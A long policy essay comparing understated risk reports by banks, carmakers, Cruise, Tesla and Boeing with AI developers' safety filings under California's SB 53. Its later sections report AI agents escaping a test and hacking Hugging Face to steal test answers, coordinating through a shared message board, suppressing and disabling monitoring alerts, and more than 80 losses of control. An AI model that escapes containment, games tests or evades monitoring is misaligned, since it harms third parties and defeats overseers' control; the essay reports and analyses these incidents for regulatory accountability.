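Large companies often borrow from a group of banks, and each bank estimates the chance that the company will default. The banks are assessing the same borrower and loan, so honest estimates should differ only because the banks have different methods or information. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared these estimates and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk.

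The link remained when Plosser and Santos allowed for each bank's usual tendency to estimate high or low, so a bank's estimates fell relative to those of its partners when its own capital fell. The bias was larger for loans that were big, risky or hard for outsiders to assess. Low-capital banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates on the loans, so they seem to have contained less information.

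In an earlier version of the study, Plosser and Santos found that banks' average estimates of the chance of default could differ by as much as one percentage point across a whole portfolio. Under the Basel II formula for a typical corporate loan, lowering the estimate from 2% a year to 1% reduces the capital a bank must hold against a $100 million loan from about $9.2 million to $7.4 million.

Comparing developers' results on the same model reveals bias even when no one knows the true risk, which makes the method attractive for an agency with few engineers. AI developers rarely assess the same model, but an agency could ask each of them to run its usual hacking tests on one publicly available model. If most reported that the model completed about 25 of 100 tasks and one reported 7, the agency would have good reason to question how that developer tests its own products. A developer could test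 the shared model more thoroughly than its own, though, so the agency should require the same tools and budgets that the developer uses for its filings.

### When the bank's own estimate starts to matter

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied German banks as they moved to rules under which their own default estimates determined how much capital they needed. The change happened in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the new rules with loans still under the old ones. They found that banks systematically underreported risk, and that banks with more to gain underreported it more.

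An earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation* found that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks had estimated. In a portfolio of 1,000 loans, that means 5 to 10 more defaults than the regulator would have expected. Loans that banks made under the new model-based approach defaulted more often than others and caused larger losses, yet required much less capital.

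The banks also charged higher interest on these loans. This is some of the best evidence that they knew about the risk, since a lender that believed a loan was safer would normally charge less for it. Different departments may have set the prices and run the regulatory model, but each bank as a whole seems to have had better information than it gave its supervisor.

In a policy brief based on the study, Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability than further complexity. They found that a complex rule failed, but they did not observe a simple one in its place. Simple rules also have drawbacks, such as treating safe and risky loans alike.

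### Cars on the road

Carmakers measure the official carbon dioxide emissions of their cars in a laboratory, under conditions the EU prescribes. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimates that new cars in Europe emitted about 9% more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and around 40% more by the late 2010s. Over that period, the EU set binding emission targets for carmakers and many countries tied car taxes to the official figure, which made a low result much more valuable.

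Starting in 2017, the EU replaced its old laboratory test, and it now requires new cars to carry a meter that records how much fuel they actually use. In March 2024 the European Commission published the first results, for cars registered in 2021. Petrol cars emitted 23.7% more than their official figures and diesel cars 18.1% more. Plug-in hybrids, which combine a battery with a fuel engine, emitted about 3.5 times their official figures. Later data from the European Environment Agency showed that hybrids registered in 2023 emitted nearly five times their official figures.

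Most of the hybrid gap probably involves no false statements. The official method assumed that drivers would charge the battery often, and many don't, so a carmaker could follow the method exactly and still publish a figure far from the truth. The same can happen with a hacking score if a law prescribes a much smaller token budget than customers routinely use. Fuel meters at least reveal such a gap, and an AI law could similarly require developers to track the largest budgets that customers use and repeat the test at that level.

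### Lying or optimistic modelling

Field data show that banks understate risk more when they gain more from doing so, but the data don't directly show what anyone was thinking. A bank has to choose how many years of data to use, how to simulate future losses and which period to base its estimates on. Each time, it can pick the option that gives the lowest risk figure without inventing any data. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on these choices by hand and found that reported risk differed systematically with the method. Banks with little capital tended to choose the less conservative methods. In a later version of the paper, they also found that banks with a more lenient simulation method reported lower risk although their actual risk was higher.

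An AI developer has even more choices of this kind, including the token budget, the number of attempts and the quality of the prompts. A team under pressure to release a model may believe that each of its choices is reasonable. The bank studies therefore strengthen the case for declared limits, which don't depend on intent, or for prescribed test conditions, despite the problem with hybrids.

These studies also suggest what an investigator might look for when intent does matter. A developer that switched to a smaller token budget shortly before an important release would resemble a bank that adopts a more lenient method when it is low on capital. A developer that files a low hacking score but charges security firms a premium for the model's hacking skills would resemble the German banks that charged more for supposedly safer loans. Neither would prove dishonesty, since the first developer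 might have been saving money on tests and the second might be using the premium to pay for customer support. But either would justify demanding the test logs.

The experiments avoid much of this uncertainty. In Gujarat, random assignment made the two groups of plants similar at the start, and the re-checks gave the researchers an independent reading to compare with each auditor's. This is much stronger evidence about what changes reporting, but it may not apply to AI laboratories, which are very different from textile factories.

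### From 473 factories to a few AI developers

The finding about who chooses and pays the auditor probably applies to AI, because it depends on auditors wanting repeat business. If anything, an AI evaluator has more reason to please its clients, because it has few potential clients and may need their cooperation to get access to future models.

Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, all doing much the same measurements. But few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and a new evaluator may need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that longer assignments may be better in complex fields where auditors need a lot of time to get to know a client. They also note that when a few large firms dominate auditing, each has a more valuable reputation to protect,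 but that recent American experience suggests reputation is not enough without oversight.

Re-checks would need adjusting too, because AI evaluators may write only a few reports a year. If each report has a 20% chance of a re-check, an auditor that falsifies ten has a $1 - 0.8^{10} = 89\%$ chance of having at least one re-checked. An AI evaluator that falsifies its only two reports in a year has a 36% chance. An agency should therefore probably arrange a re-check of every AI evaluation report, even if that means repeating only some of the tasks in each.

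In Gujarat, the colleges took the same kind of sample at the same place, typically ten days after the auditor, and nobody disputed how to measure the pollutants. Re-testing an AI model with the developer's token budget would catch invented or selectively reported results, but not a score that was low only because the budget was small.

The numerical results from banking apply less well to AI than the general pattern does. Begley and colleagues could count bad days over many quarters, and Behn and colleagues could wait to see which borrowers defaulted. An AI developer may release a new model every few months, and the disaster that its risk rating concerns may never happen. There are also too few developers to estimate how strongly financial pressure affects their filings. But banks understated risk most when they had a lot to gain from a low figure and outsiders found the risk hard to assess,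 and both conditions describe frontier AI fairly well.

The small number of developers also limits what an agency could learn from its own experiment. If it randomly assigned independent evaluators to three of six developers, there would be 20 ways to choose the three. Even if those three all filed higher hacking scores than the other three, this would happen by chance one time in 20.

An agency could get more data by randomising across models instead. If each of the six developers released four models a year, the agency could pick two from each, tell the developer that an outsider would repeat the tests on those two, and see whether it reported higher scores for them than for the others. This would combine the Danish letters with the comparison of the same audit firms under two systems. It would give the agency 24 filings a year to compare, and differences between developers would not distort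 the result. The agency would have to warn developers before they ran their own tests, because a later warning could change only what they reported, not how thoroughly they tested.

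## Cases of companies that misled a technical regulator

Cruise left the worst part of a crash out of its reports to the authorities. Volkswagen hid software that cheated on emissions tests, and Boeing employees misdescribed flight-control software to the officials who set pilot training. Tesla described its driver-assistance system accurately to its regulator but misled its customers about it. No authority needed estoppel in these cases. Outsiders or accidents usually exposed the problem before routine inspection did.

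### Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car ran her over and stopped. It failed to detect that she was underneath and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, including what happened after the impact. Its report the next day left out the dragging, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Employees had tried to show officials a video that morning, but a technical fault stopped the crucial part from playing. They sent NHTSA a copy that afternoon but didn't correct the report, and a second report ten days after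 the crash also left out the dragging. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the video, which it had requested.

A Cruise employee also told an analyst at the California Public Utilities Commission by phone that the car had stopped immediately on impact. The commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) recounts that commission staff later learned, in a meeting with officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), that the DMV was trying to get a longer video. The commission received the full video on 19 October. Five days later, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise claimed in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with all three agencies.

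Three authorities then penalized much the same omission under different rules:

- The utilities commission forbids companies to mislead it, even by accident. Cruise paid $7,500 for each of 15 days, or $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) reports was the maximum.
- NHTSA's reporting order requires complete crash reports. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and accept at least two years of extra oversight, although it maintained that it had conducted a reasonable review in good faith, as Products Liability Law Reporter notes.
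- Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record intending to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. In November 2024 it admitted the offence and agreed to a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years, on condition that Cruise kept to the agreement.

These penalties total about $2.1 million. Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist (2024). Losing its permit probably hurt the company more than the penalties or the payment, since Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and GM ended funding for its robotaxi business in December 2024.

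The criminal fine was a third of NHTSA's penalty, although prosecutors had to meet a harder standard. The case suggests that handing over raw evidence doesn't excuse a false summary. An AI developer that filed the score of 8 hacking tasks and attached logs containing the 30 could still face a charge if it meant to mislead.

### The investors' case against Cruise and GM

GM shareholders sued over what the companies had said about the crash and the technology. In March 2025, Judge Shalina Kumar decided which claims in *Shamoon v. GM* could go forward. In her opinion, which FindLaw published as *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, she assumed that the investors' factual allegations were true, as courts do at that stage.

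The judge let the investors' claims about Cruise's use of the term "Level 4" proceed because the engineering standard sets requirements that a car can fail to meet. A Level 4 car must do all the driving within its stated operating conditions and bring itself to a safe stop when it can't continue. The investors alleged that Cruise cars often stalled in traffic and that remote staff directed them 2% to 4% of the time.

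The claims over "fully driverless" mostly failed because GM had repeatedly explained that the phrase meant a car with no driver inside. Cruise had also disclosed its use of remote operators, and California's regulations provided for them. One executive went further and said that the cars operated with "the human out of the loop." The judge accepted that this could be false, but dismissed the claim because the investors hadn't shown that the executive knew about the remote staff's role or recklessly ignored it.

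The investors' challenge to Cruise's claim that its cars were "safer than a human driver" failed because they described many mistakes by the cars but gave no comparable figures for human drivers. An AI developer's claim that its model gives criminals little help beyond what they can find online would be similarly hard to disprove unless someone had measured how well they do without the model.

Pao and colleagues, the Cooley lawyers, read the ruling as using the regulatory record as a benchmark for Cruise's public statements. The opinion is narrower than that, because the judge tested "Level 4" against the engineering standard, not against anything Cruise had filed. Cruise's dealings with regulators were relevant mainly to whether it had acted with scienter in its statements to the press about the crash. Cruise had withheld the full video from some regulators, and the judge saw no legitimate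 reason for doing so. A filing that contradicts a public claim may therefore help to prove scienter, but the ruling doesn't establish that the contradiction proves the claim false.

The judge let claims proceed against Cruise's chief executive and chief operating officer, who allegedly received monthly reports on how often remote staff intervened. GM's executives had attended meetings about the technology, but she found nothing to suggest that they had seen those details. Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) reports that she dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its executives in February 2026 because they hadn't made the statements still at issue. The investors later asked the court to let them sue as a class, according to Law360's timeline of *Shamoon v. General Motors*. No court has yet decided whether Cruise's "Level 4" claims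 were false.

### Tesla

In late 2020, a Tesla lawyer wrote to the California DMV that the company's new city-driving feature left its cars at Level 2, meaning a human must supervise at all times. This classification benefited Tesla because companies testing more autonomous cars in California need a permit and must report crashes and human takeovers.

Tesla's filing was accurate, but its advertising gave a different impression. The company sold the system as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability." From May 2021, its website described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat," according to *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (California DMV, 2025).

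The DMV could compare Tesla's statements using only the letters it had and the public website. It also had notes of a March 2021 call in which Tesla's director of Autopilot software said that a tweet by chief executive Elon Musk didn't match engineering reality. A transparency group obtained the letters and notes through public-records requests and published them. California's confidential AI risk summaries are exempt from such requests, so outsiders couldn't compare them with developers' public claims.

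The California DMV accused Tesla of violating state rules against misleading vehicle advertising. Tesla replied that it repeatedly told drivers to supervise the car, and that "capability" referred to what its cars would do after future software updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). An administrative law judge rejected these arguments after a five-day hearing in July 2025. Electrek (2026) reports that she found Tesla's naming followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity" to mislead consumers.

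She proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV adopted her findings in December 2025 but instead gave Tesla 60 days to change its marketing. According to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving", and it avoided both suspensions when it stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing.

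On 13 February 2026 Tesla sued to overturn the decision. Tech Times' *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Autopilot, Full Self-Driving Marketing Restrictions* (2026) reports that the company calls the finding wrong and unconstitutional and argues that the DMV never showed that customers were misled. The suit appears to be undecided.

Tesla has therefore lost a product name and paid legal fees because of the DMV's case. It lost far more in a private lawsuit over a 2019 crash, a $243 million case in which its marketing of Autopilot came under close scrutiny. But private suits have limits too. In October 2026 a federal appeals court broke up a class action by Tesla buyers because nothing proved that all of them had seen the same website statement, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*.

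Estoppel came up only as a defence. Tesla argued, in effect, that the DMV had waited too long to object because it had known about the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016, but this argument did not allow Tesla to keep the names.

The DMV only needed to compare two documents because it and Tesla agreed about what the cars could do. An AI developer that filed a score of 8 and advertised a much higher one would probably dispute which score was right. If the true score is 30, a rule about advertising would not address the false filing.

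### Volkswagen

To sell diesel cars in the United States, Volkswagen had to apply for certificates showing that they met limits on nitrogen oxides. The applications had to describe any software that changed how the emission controls worked. The cars passed the laboratory tests, but Volkswagen left out of its applications the software that detected the pattern of an official test, ran the controls fully during it, and weakened them on the road.

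The International Council on Clean Transportation commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on the road with portable equipment. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW tested in the same way generally stayed within the limit, so road driving alone couldn't explain the Volkswagens' high emissions.

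The measurements didn't prove that Volkswagen had cheated, because the legal limit applied to the laboratory test. For more than a year, Volkswagen took advantage of this by blaming technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and it recalled cars for a software update that didn't fix them. An AI developer could similarly attribute the gap between 8 and 30 to the outside tester's larger token budget.

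California's air regulator kept testing and varied the laboratory procedure so that the software wouldn't detect the test. The regulator and the EPA refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the results. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed his supervisors and told a California official that the cars behaved differently during tests. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating in September.

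The EPA had two main grounds for a civil case against Volkswagen. The first was that the cars differed from the description in the company's applications, which, as in the Hyundai and Kia case, the EPA could establish without proving intent. The second was that the cars contained a banned "defeat device."

Prosecutors had to prove intent in the Volkswagen case. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods with false statements. It paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. Earlier settlements had committed it to spend up to $14.7 billion, mostly on buying back cars and compensating their owners. Two employees went to prison in the United States, one for seven years. Volkswagen has put the worldwide cost at more than €30 billion.

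Most of the money in Volkswagen's 2016 settlements went toward undoing the harm. That was possible because the company could buy back or repair each car, which an AI developer couldn't do with a model people had already downloaded.

### Boeing

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to fly enough like older 737s that pilots could switch to it after a short computer course. A simulator training requirement would have made the aircraft less attractive to airlines, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators imposed one.

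The plan depended partly on what the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew about MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command. Boeing first told the FAA that MCAS would work only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, and a safety assessment stated that it could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to low-speed flight and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees.

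In November 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, noticed in a simulator that the flight-control system MCAS operated at low speed. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)." He didn't correct the account he had given the FAA's training officials, and he later asked them to leave MCAS out of their report on pilot training, which they did. His earlier statement had been sincere, so Boeing's criminal liability came from its failure to update it. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it honestly filed a test result, found a much higher one a month later, and let officials continue to rely on the first.

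Those officials did not learn that MCAS operated at low speed until after a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. A second crashed in Ethiopia the following March. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

The FAA's reliance on delegated certification made the change easier to miss. US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf, and the FAA had delegated most of the work on the MAX. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA test pilots knew about the more powerful MCAS, but key certification engineers and training officials didn't. Delegation was only part of the problem, because the FAA's own officials decided on pilot training and relied on Boeing's description of MCAS to do so. In December 2020 Congress restricted delegation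 for critical new features and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS.

Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by obstructing the FAA's evaluation, an offence that requires intent. In January 2021 they agreed to defer the case in return for $2.5 billion, mostly compensation for airlines. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, based on Boeing's estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training. A fine that only matches the gain is a weak deterrent, although Boeing's other payments and the worldwide grounding of the MAX cost the company many times more than the fine.

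The case took almost five more years to end. In 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had breached the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal, partly because of how it said an independent monitor would be chosen. The department then agreed to drop the charge if Boeing committed more than $1.1 billion to fines, the victims' families and safety improvements. The judge dismissed the case in November 2025. He wrote that he doubted the dismissal served the public interest, but that he had no power to prevent it.

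Forkner was the only person prosecutors charged, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers hadn't told him about the changes to MCAS. The acquittal didn't undo Boeing's agreement, because the company had already accepted responsibility for deceiving the FAA through him and a colleague. But it shows how difficult it is to prove what one employee in a large company intended.

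### Figure, omission or intent

The table lists who exposed each problem and what the authorities punished.

| Company | Who exposed the gap | What the authorities punished | Need to prove intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | State and federal officials, using video from Cruise | An omission from crash reports | Only in the criminal case |
| Tesla | The DMV, using public advertising | Misleading product names and descriptions | No |
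| Volkswagen | University researchers, then regulators and an employee | Cars that broke their certificates; hidden software; lying about both | Only in the criminal case |
| Boeing | Investigators, after a fatal crash | Deceiving officials about MCAS | Yes |

Only Volkswagen's case depended on a numerical limit. The limit was useful because, once the company admitted using the software, the EPA could treat every car as a violation without investigating who had approved the design. Boeing had also filed a figure, 0.6 degrees, but exceeding it did not automatically invalidate the aircraft's approval. Prosecutors instead based their case on the misleading description and on intent.

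Penalties seem to have depended less on intent than on the number of products, the harm they caused and the maximum each law allowed. Cruise paid $500,000 for a crime it admitted, whereas Volkswagen paid $1.5 billion in civil penalties alone. Cruise's case in California shows the effect of the legal maximum. The state utilities commission's opening order had also cited a rule allowing up to $100,000 per offence, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. Fifteen days at that rate would have come to $1.5 million instead of $112,500.

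Estoppel would have added little, because the regulators wanted to prove the companies' accounts false, not hold the companies to them. Boeing's 2021 agreement later imposed something like estoppel by barring the company from publicly contradicting the facts it had admitted. A state that settled with an AI developer could ask for the same promise about a model's true test results.

Regulators' power to stop companies from selling or operating was often more effective than their fines. Volkswagen admitted to its emissions-cheating software while awaiting approval of its next models, and Tesla changed its marketing as a suspension deadline approached. California's SB 53 gives no agency comparable power over the release of an AI model.

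### Companies nobody caught

These four cases can't show how often companies mislead regulators or get away with it. They became famous because something went badly wrong or because the product was easy for outsiders to examine. Volkswagen began selling the affected cars about seven years before it confessed, and it might have kept selling them for much longer without the university tests.

Later scrutiny gave some signs of what regulators had missed. After NHTSA began examining Cruise's account of the October crash, the company amended four reports on other crashes to add detail. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EPA expanded its testing and accused Fiat Chrysler and Daimler of using undisclosed emissions software. Both companies settled without admitting the allegations.

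Settlements also limit what we can learn from these cases, because Cruise, Volkswagen and Boeing negotiated the facts they admitted, and no trial tested the official accounts of what each company as a whole had known. Companies that lie without getting caught may also differ from these three, for example by keeping fewer records, involving fewer employees, or choosing claims that are harder to check.

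Misleading claims by AI developers could be harder to detect in some ways. Outsiders can measure a car's exhaust or find video of a crash, but an understated score on a hacking test may leave no evidence outside the company until someone uses the model in an attack. Independent researchers can test a model once it is public, as the West Virginia team tested cars that anyone could buy. They can't test a model that a developer uses only internally, which is the use that California's confidential risk summaries cover.

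## How AI developers' claims have been tested since January 2026

No court or regulator appears to have penalized an AI developer for a false safety filing. Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a watchdog group has twice accused OpenAI of breaking its published promises, and California has sued the company under older laws for allegedly misleading the public about its testing. OpenAI disputes the accusations, and no court has ruled on them. Separately, Anthropic's prospectus describes to investors some of the same dangers that the company's safety reports cover.

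### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first to reach "High" for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, meaning it might help cause significant harm, especially if people automated its use. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the framework requires extra safeguards for models with high cyber risk, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, said that OpenAI seemed to have released the model without these safeguards.

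OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified this in the system card published with the model. It also said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, citing indirect tests and its own experts' judgement.

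Critics rejected both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI says it does not yet have a definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

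If the Midas Project reads OpenAI's framework correctly, OpenAI probably broke SB 53 even if it sincerely believed it had complied, because the law's good-faith exception covers statements, not breaches of a framework. SB 53 does not settle the harder question of who should benefit when a framework is unclear. Judges often interpret an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it, and OpenAI wrote its own framework. Courts are reluctant to penalize people under rules too vague to follow, but that defence is weaker for a company that wrote the rule itself.

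The note in the system card helps OpenAI only if the framework could already be read in the narrower sense. If the note changed the framework's meaning, OpenAI should have amended the framework and published a justification, as SB 53 requires for material changes.

Under OpenAI's reading, the dispute is about a rating. A court that borrowed the *Omnicare* rule on opinions would ask whether OpenAI believed that the model lacked autonomy, and whether it had left out test results that suggested otherwise. OpenAI's disclosure that it relied on indirect tests would count in its favour. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have brought a case over this model.

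### The missing risk tiers

The second dispute is simpler, because it concerns ratings that OpenAI did not publish at all. In May 2026 the company issued a Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. As Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, explains, OpenAI undertook to assess each new model for four dangers:

- cyber offence
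- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

It would place the model in one of three tiers for each danger, each with its own safeguards. But OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing tiers for any of them. The Midas Project counts at least three violations. Three violations would cost OpenAI $3 million at SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million each. If a court treated each of the 12 missing ratings as a violation, the maximum would be $12 million.

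OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It described the older Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with specific legal requirements. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older framework and rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's best argument is therefore that it did the required work but reported it under different headings.

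That argument is plausible for cyber offence, since anyone who reads Astra's system card learns that OpenAI gave the model its highest rating. It is much weaker for loss of control (an AI escaping human control), which the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI's own models had also demonstrated that danger in July.

OpenAI could also say that it promised only to assign tiers, not to publish them, and that it assigned them internally. But SB 53 requires large developers to summarise the results of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model. OpenAI should therefore have summarised the results if it assessed loss of control, and it appears to have broken its framework if it didn't. The attorney general could find out whether it did the assessment by asking for the internal ratings.

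An official could check this allegation in an afternoon using only the framework and three system cards, without testing a model. That makes it a better first case for SB 53 than the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, although the state does not appear to have brought either case.

### Rewriting a promise

OpenAI could probably have avoided both disputes by amending its frameworks before it released the models. Calvin complained that, with GPT-5.3-Codex, the company had neither admitted departing from its plan nor updated the plan first. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, has pointed out that SB 53 requires little of companies because they can change their own rules.

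Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, shows how revision can weaken a commitment. In *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a longtime critic recalled that some employees described the policy as binding the company "to a mast". The original policy implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but also let the company revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with qualitative ones. Within a week, SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

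A critic cited in *What could be more topical on the EAF* accuses Anthropic of removing other commitments without openly acknowledging it. The critic says these include planning for pauses and defining the next level of safeguards before training models at the current level. The policy was voluntary at the time, and no authority has found that Anthropic broke the law by changing it.

Employees or investors who trusted the original policy might invoke promissory estoppel, which can bind a speaker to a promise that others predictably relied on. The clause allowing revisions would be a serious obstacle, because people can't easily show that they reasonably relied on a term the company had reserved the right to change.

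SB 53 makes such changes more visible but doesn't prevent them. A developer can't excuse an earlier breach by rewriting its framework, since the version in force at the time still applies. A dishonest justification might violate the ban on false statements. But a developer that gives an honest reason, such as not wanting to fall behind its rivals, can lawfully lower its standards before the next release.

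### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had given them. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they left notes for one another, and that about 700 joined the attack.

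This was the best-known AI safety failure of the year, yet SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told state legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The law requires developers to report a short list of incidents, such as those that cause death or injury. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Later that month OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

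An outside investigation was too limited to establish what OpenAI knew when it assured people that its testing was safe, or whether it had misled anyone. The company gave the research groups METR and Redwood Research access to records from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the groups also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the failures.

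### People v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that it was the first suit by any state over the cyberattacks. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about how it tests its models. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded in statements to news organisations, including the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

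The table separates what the state alleges from what OpenAI has acknowledged or said in reply.

| Subject | The state's allegation | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | It was the foreseeable result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment | OpenAI acknowledges the attack and calls it unprecedented |
| Safety assurances | OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight, but removed safeguards during testing and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | The suit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified |
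| Other incidents | OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | The state says this figure came from OpenAI |
| Cooperation | OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages | OpenAI says it has published detailed reports and will keep working with the state |

#### The assurances and the 80 incidents

The state says OpenAI repeatedly assured people that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. The complaint alleges that the company instead broke its own internal policies and kept running tests despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

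The exact wording of the assurances will matter, but the introduction to the complaint mostly paraphrases them. "Robust monitoring" may be too vague to be false, but a promise of "constant oversight" could be tested in the same way as Cruise's claim about "Level 4" cars. Even if OpenAI believed its assurances, that would not be a complete defence under the Unfair Competition Law.

The figure of more than 80 losses of control comes from OpenAI's disclosures to the attorney general, so the state can probably use it as OpenAI's own statement. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". But International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

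It is also unclear how serious most of the incidents were, or how many tests OpenAI ran in total. A claim of strict control would be hard to defend if 80 tests in 1,000 went wrong, but if it was 80 in ten million, OpenAI could argue that its controls nearly always worked. The dates matter too, because a company that knew about 40 incidents when it praised its own oversight is in a much worse position than one that found them later by searching old logs.

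The state also cites OpenAI's later publications. In October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. In November it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. These findings make earlier assurances look doubtful, but the state still has to show that the assurances were misleading when OpenAI gave them.

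OpenAI supplied much of this evidence itself, and using it against the company could make other developers more reluctant to publish their failures. A court could reduce that risk by giving OpenAI credit for disclosure when it sets a penalty. OpenAI also made a new promise that others can hold it to when it published rules for disclosing incidents on 16 September. It said it would err on the side of transparency even when it was unsure how much an incident mattered.

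OpenAI's alleged refusal to give details is harder to judge. The state says it received "a smattering" of public information and that the full extent of the problem remains unknown. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons to redact some records, such as protecting the companies its agents attacked. A judge can order OpenAI to produce records under the existing subpoenas or as part of the lawsuit, so the state may get the details whether or not it wins.

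#### The role of SB 53

The complaint makes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. Neither directly seeks SB 53's own penalty, but SB 53 could still be relevant because the Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that break other laws. Bonta's office does not appear to have explained publicly why it chose these claims.

One likely reason is that SB 53's ban on false statements by developers mainly concerns catastrophic risk, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have fallen far short of the law's threshold for that. OpenAI could argue that its assurances were about ordinary test security. The older law covers such assurances and has no threshold of harm.

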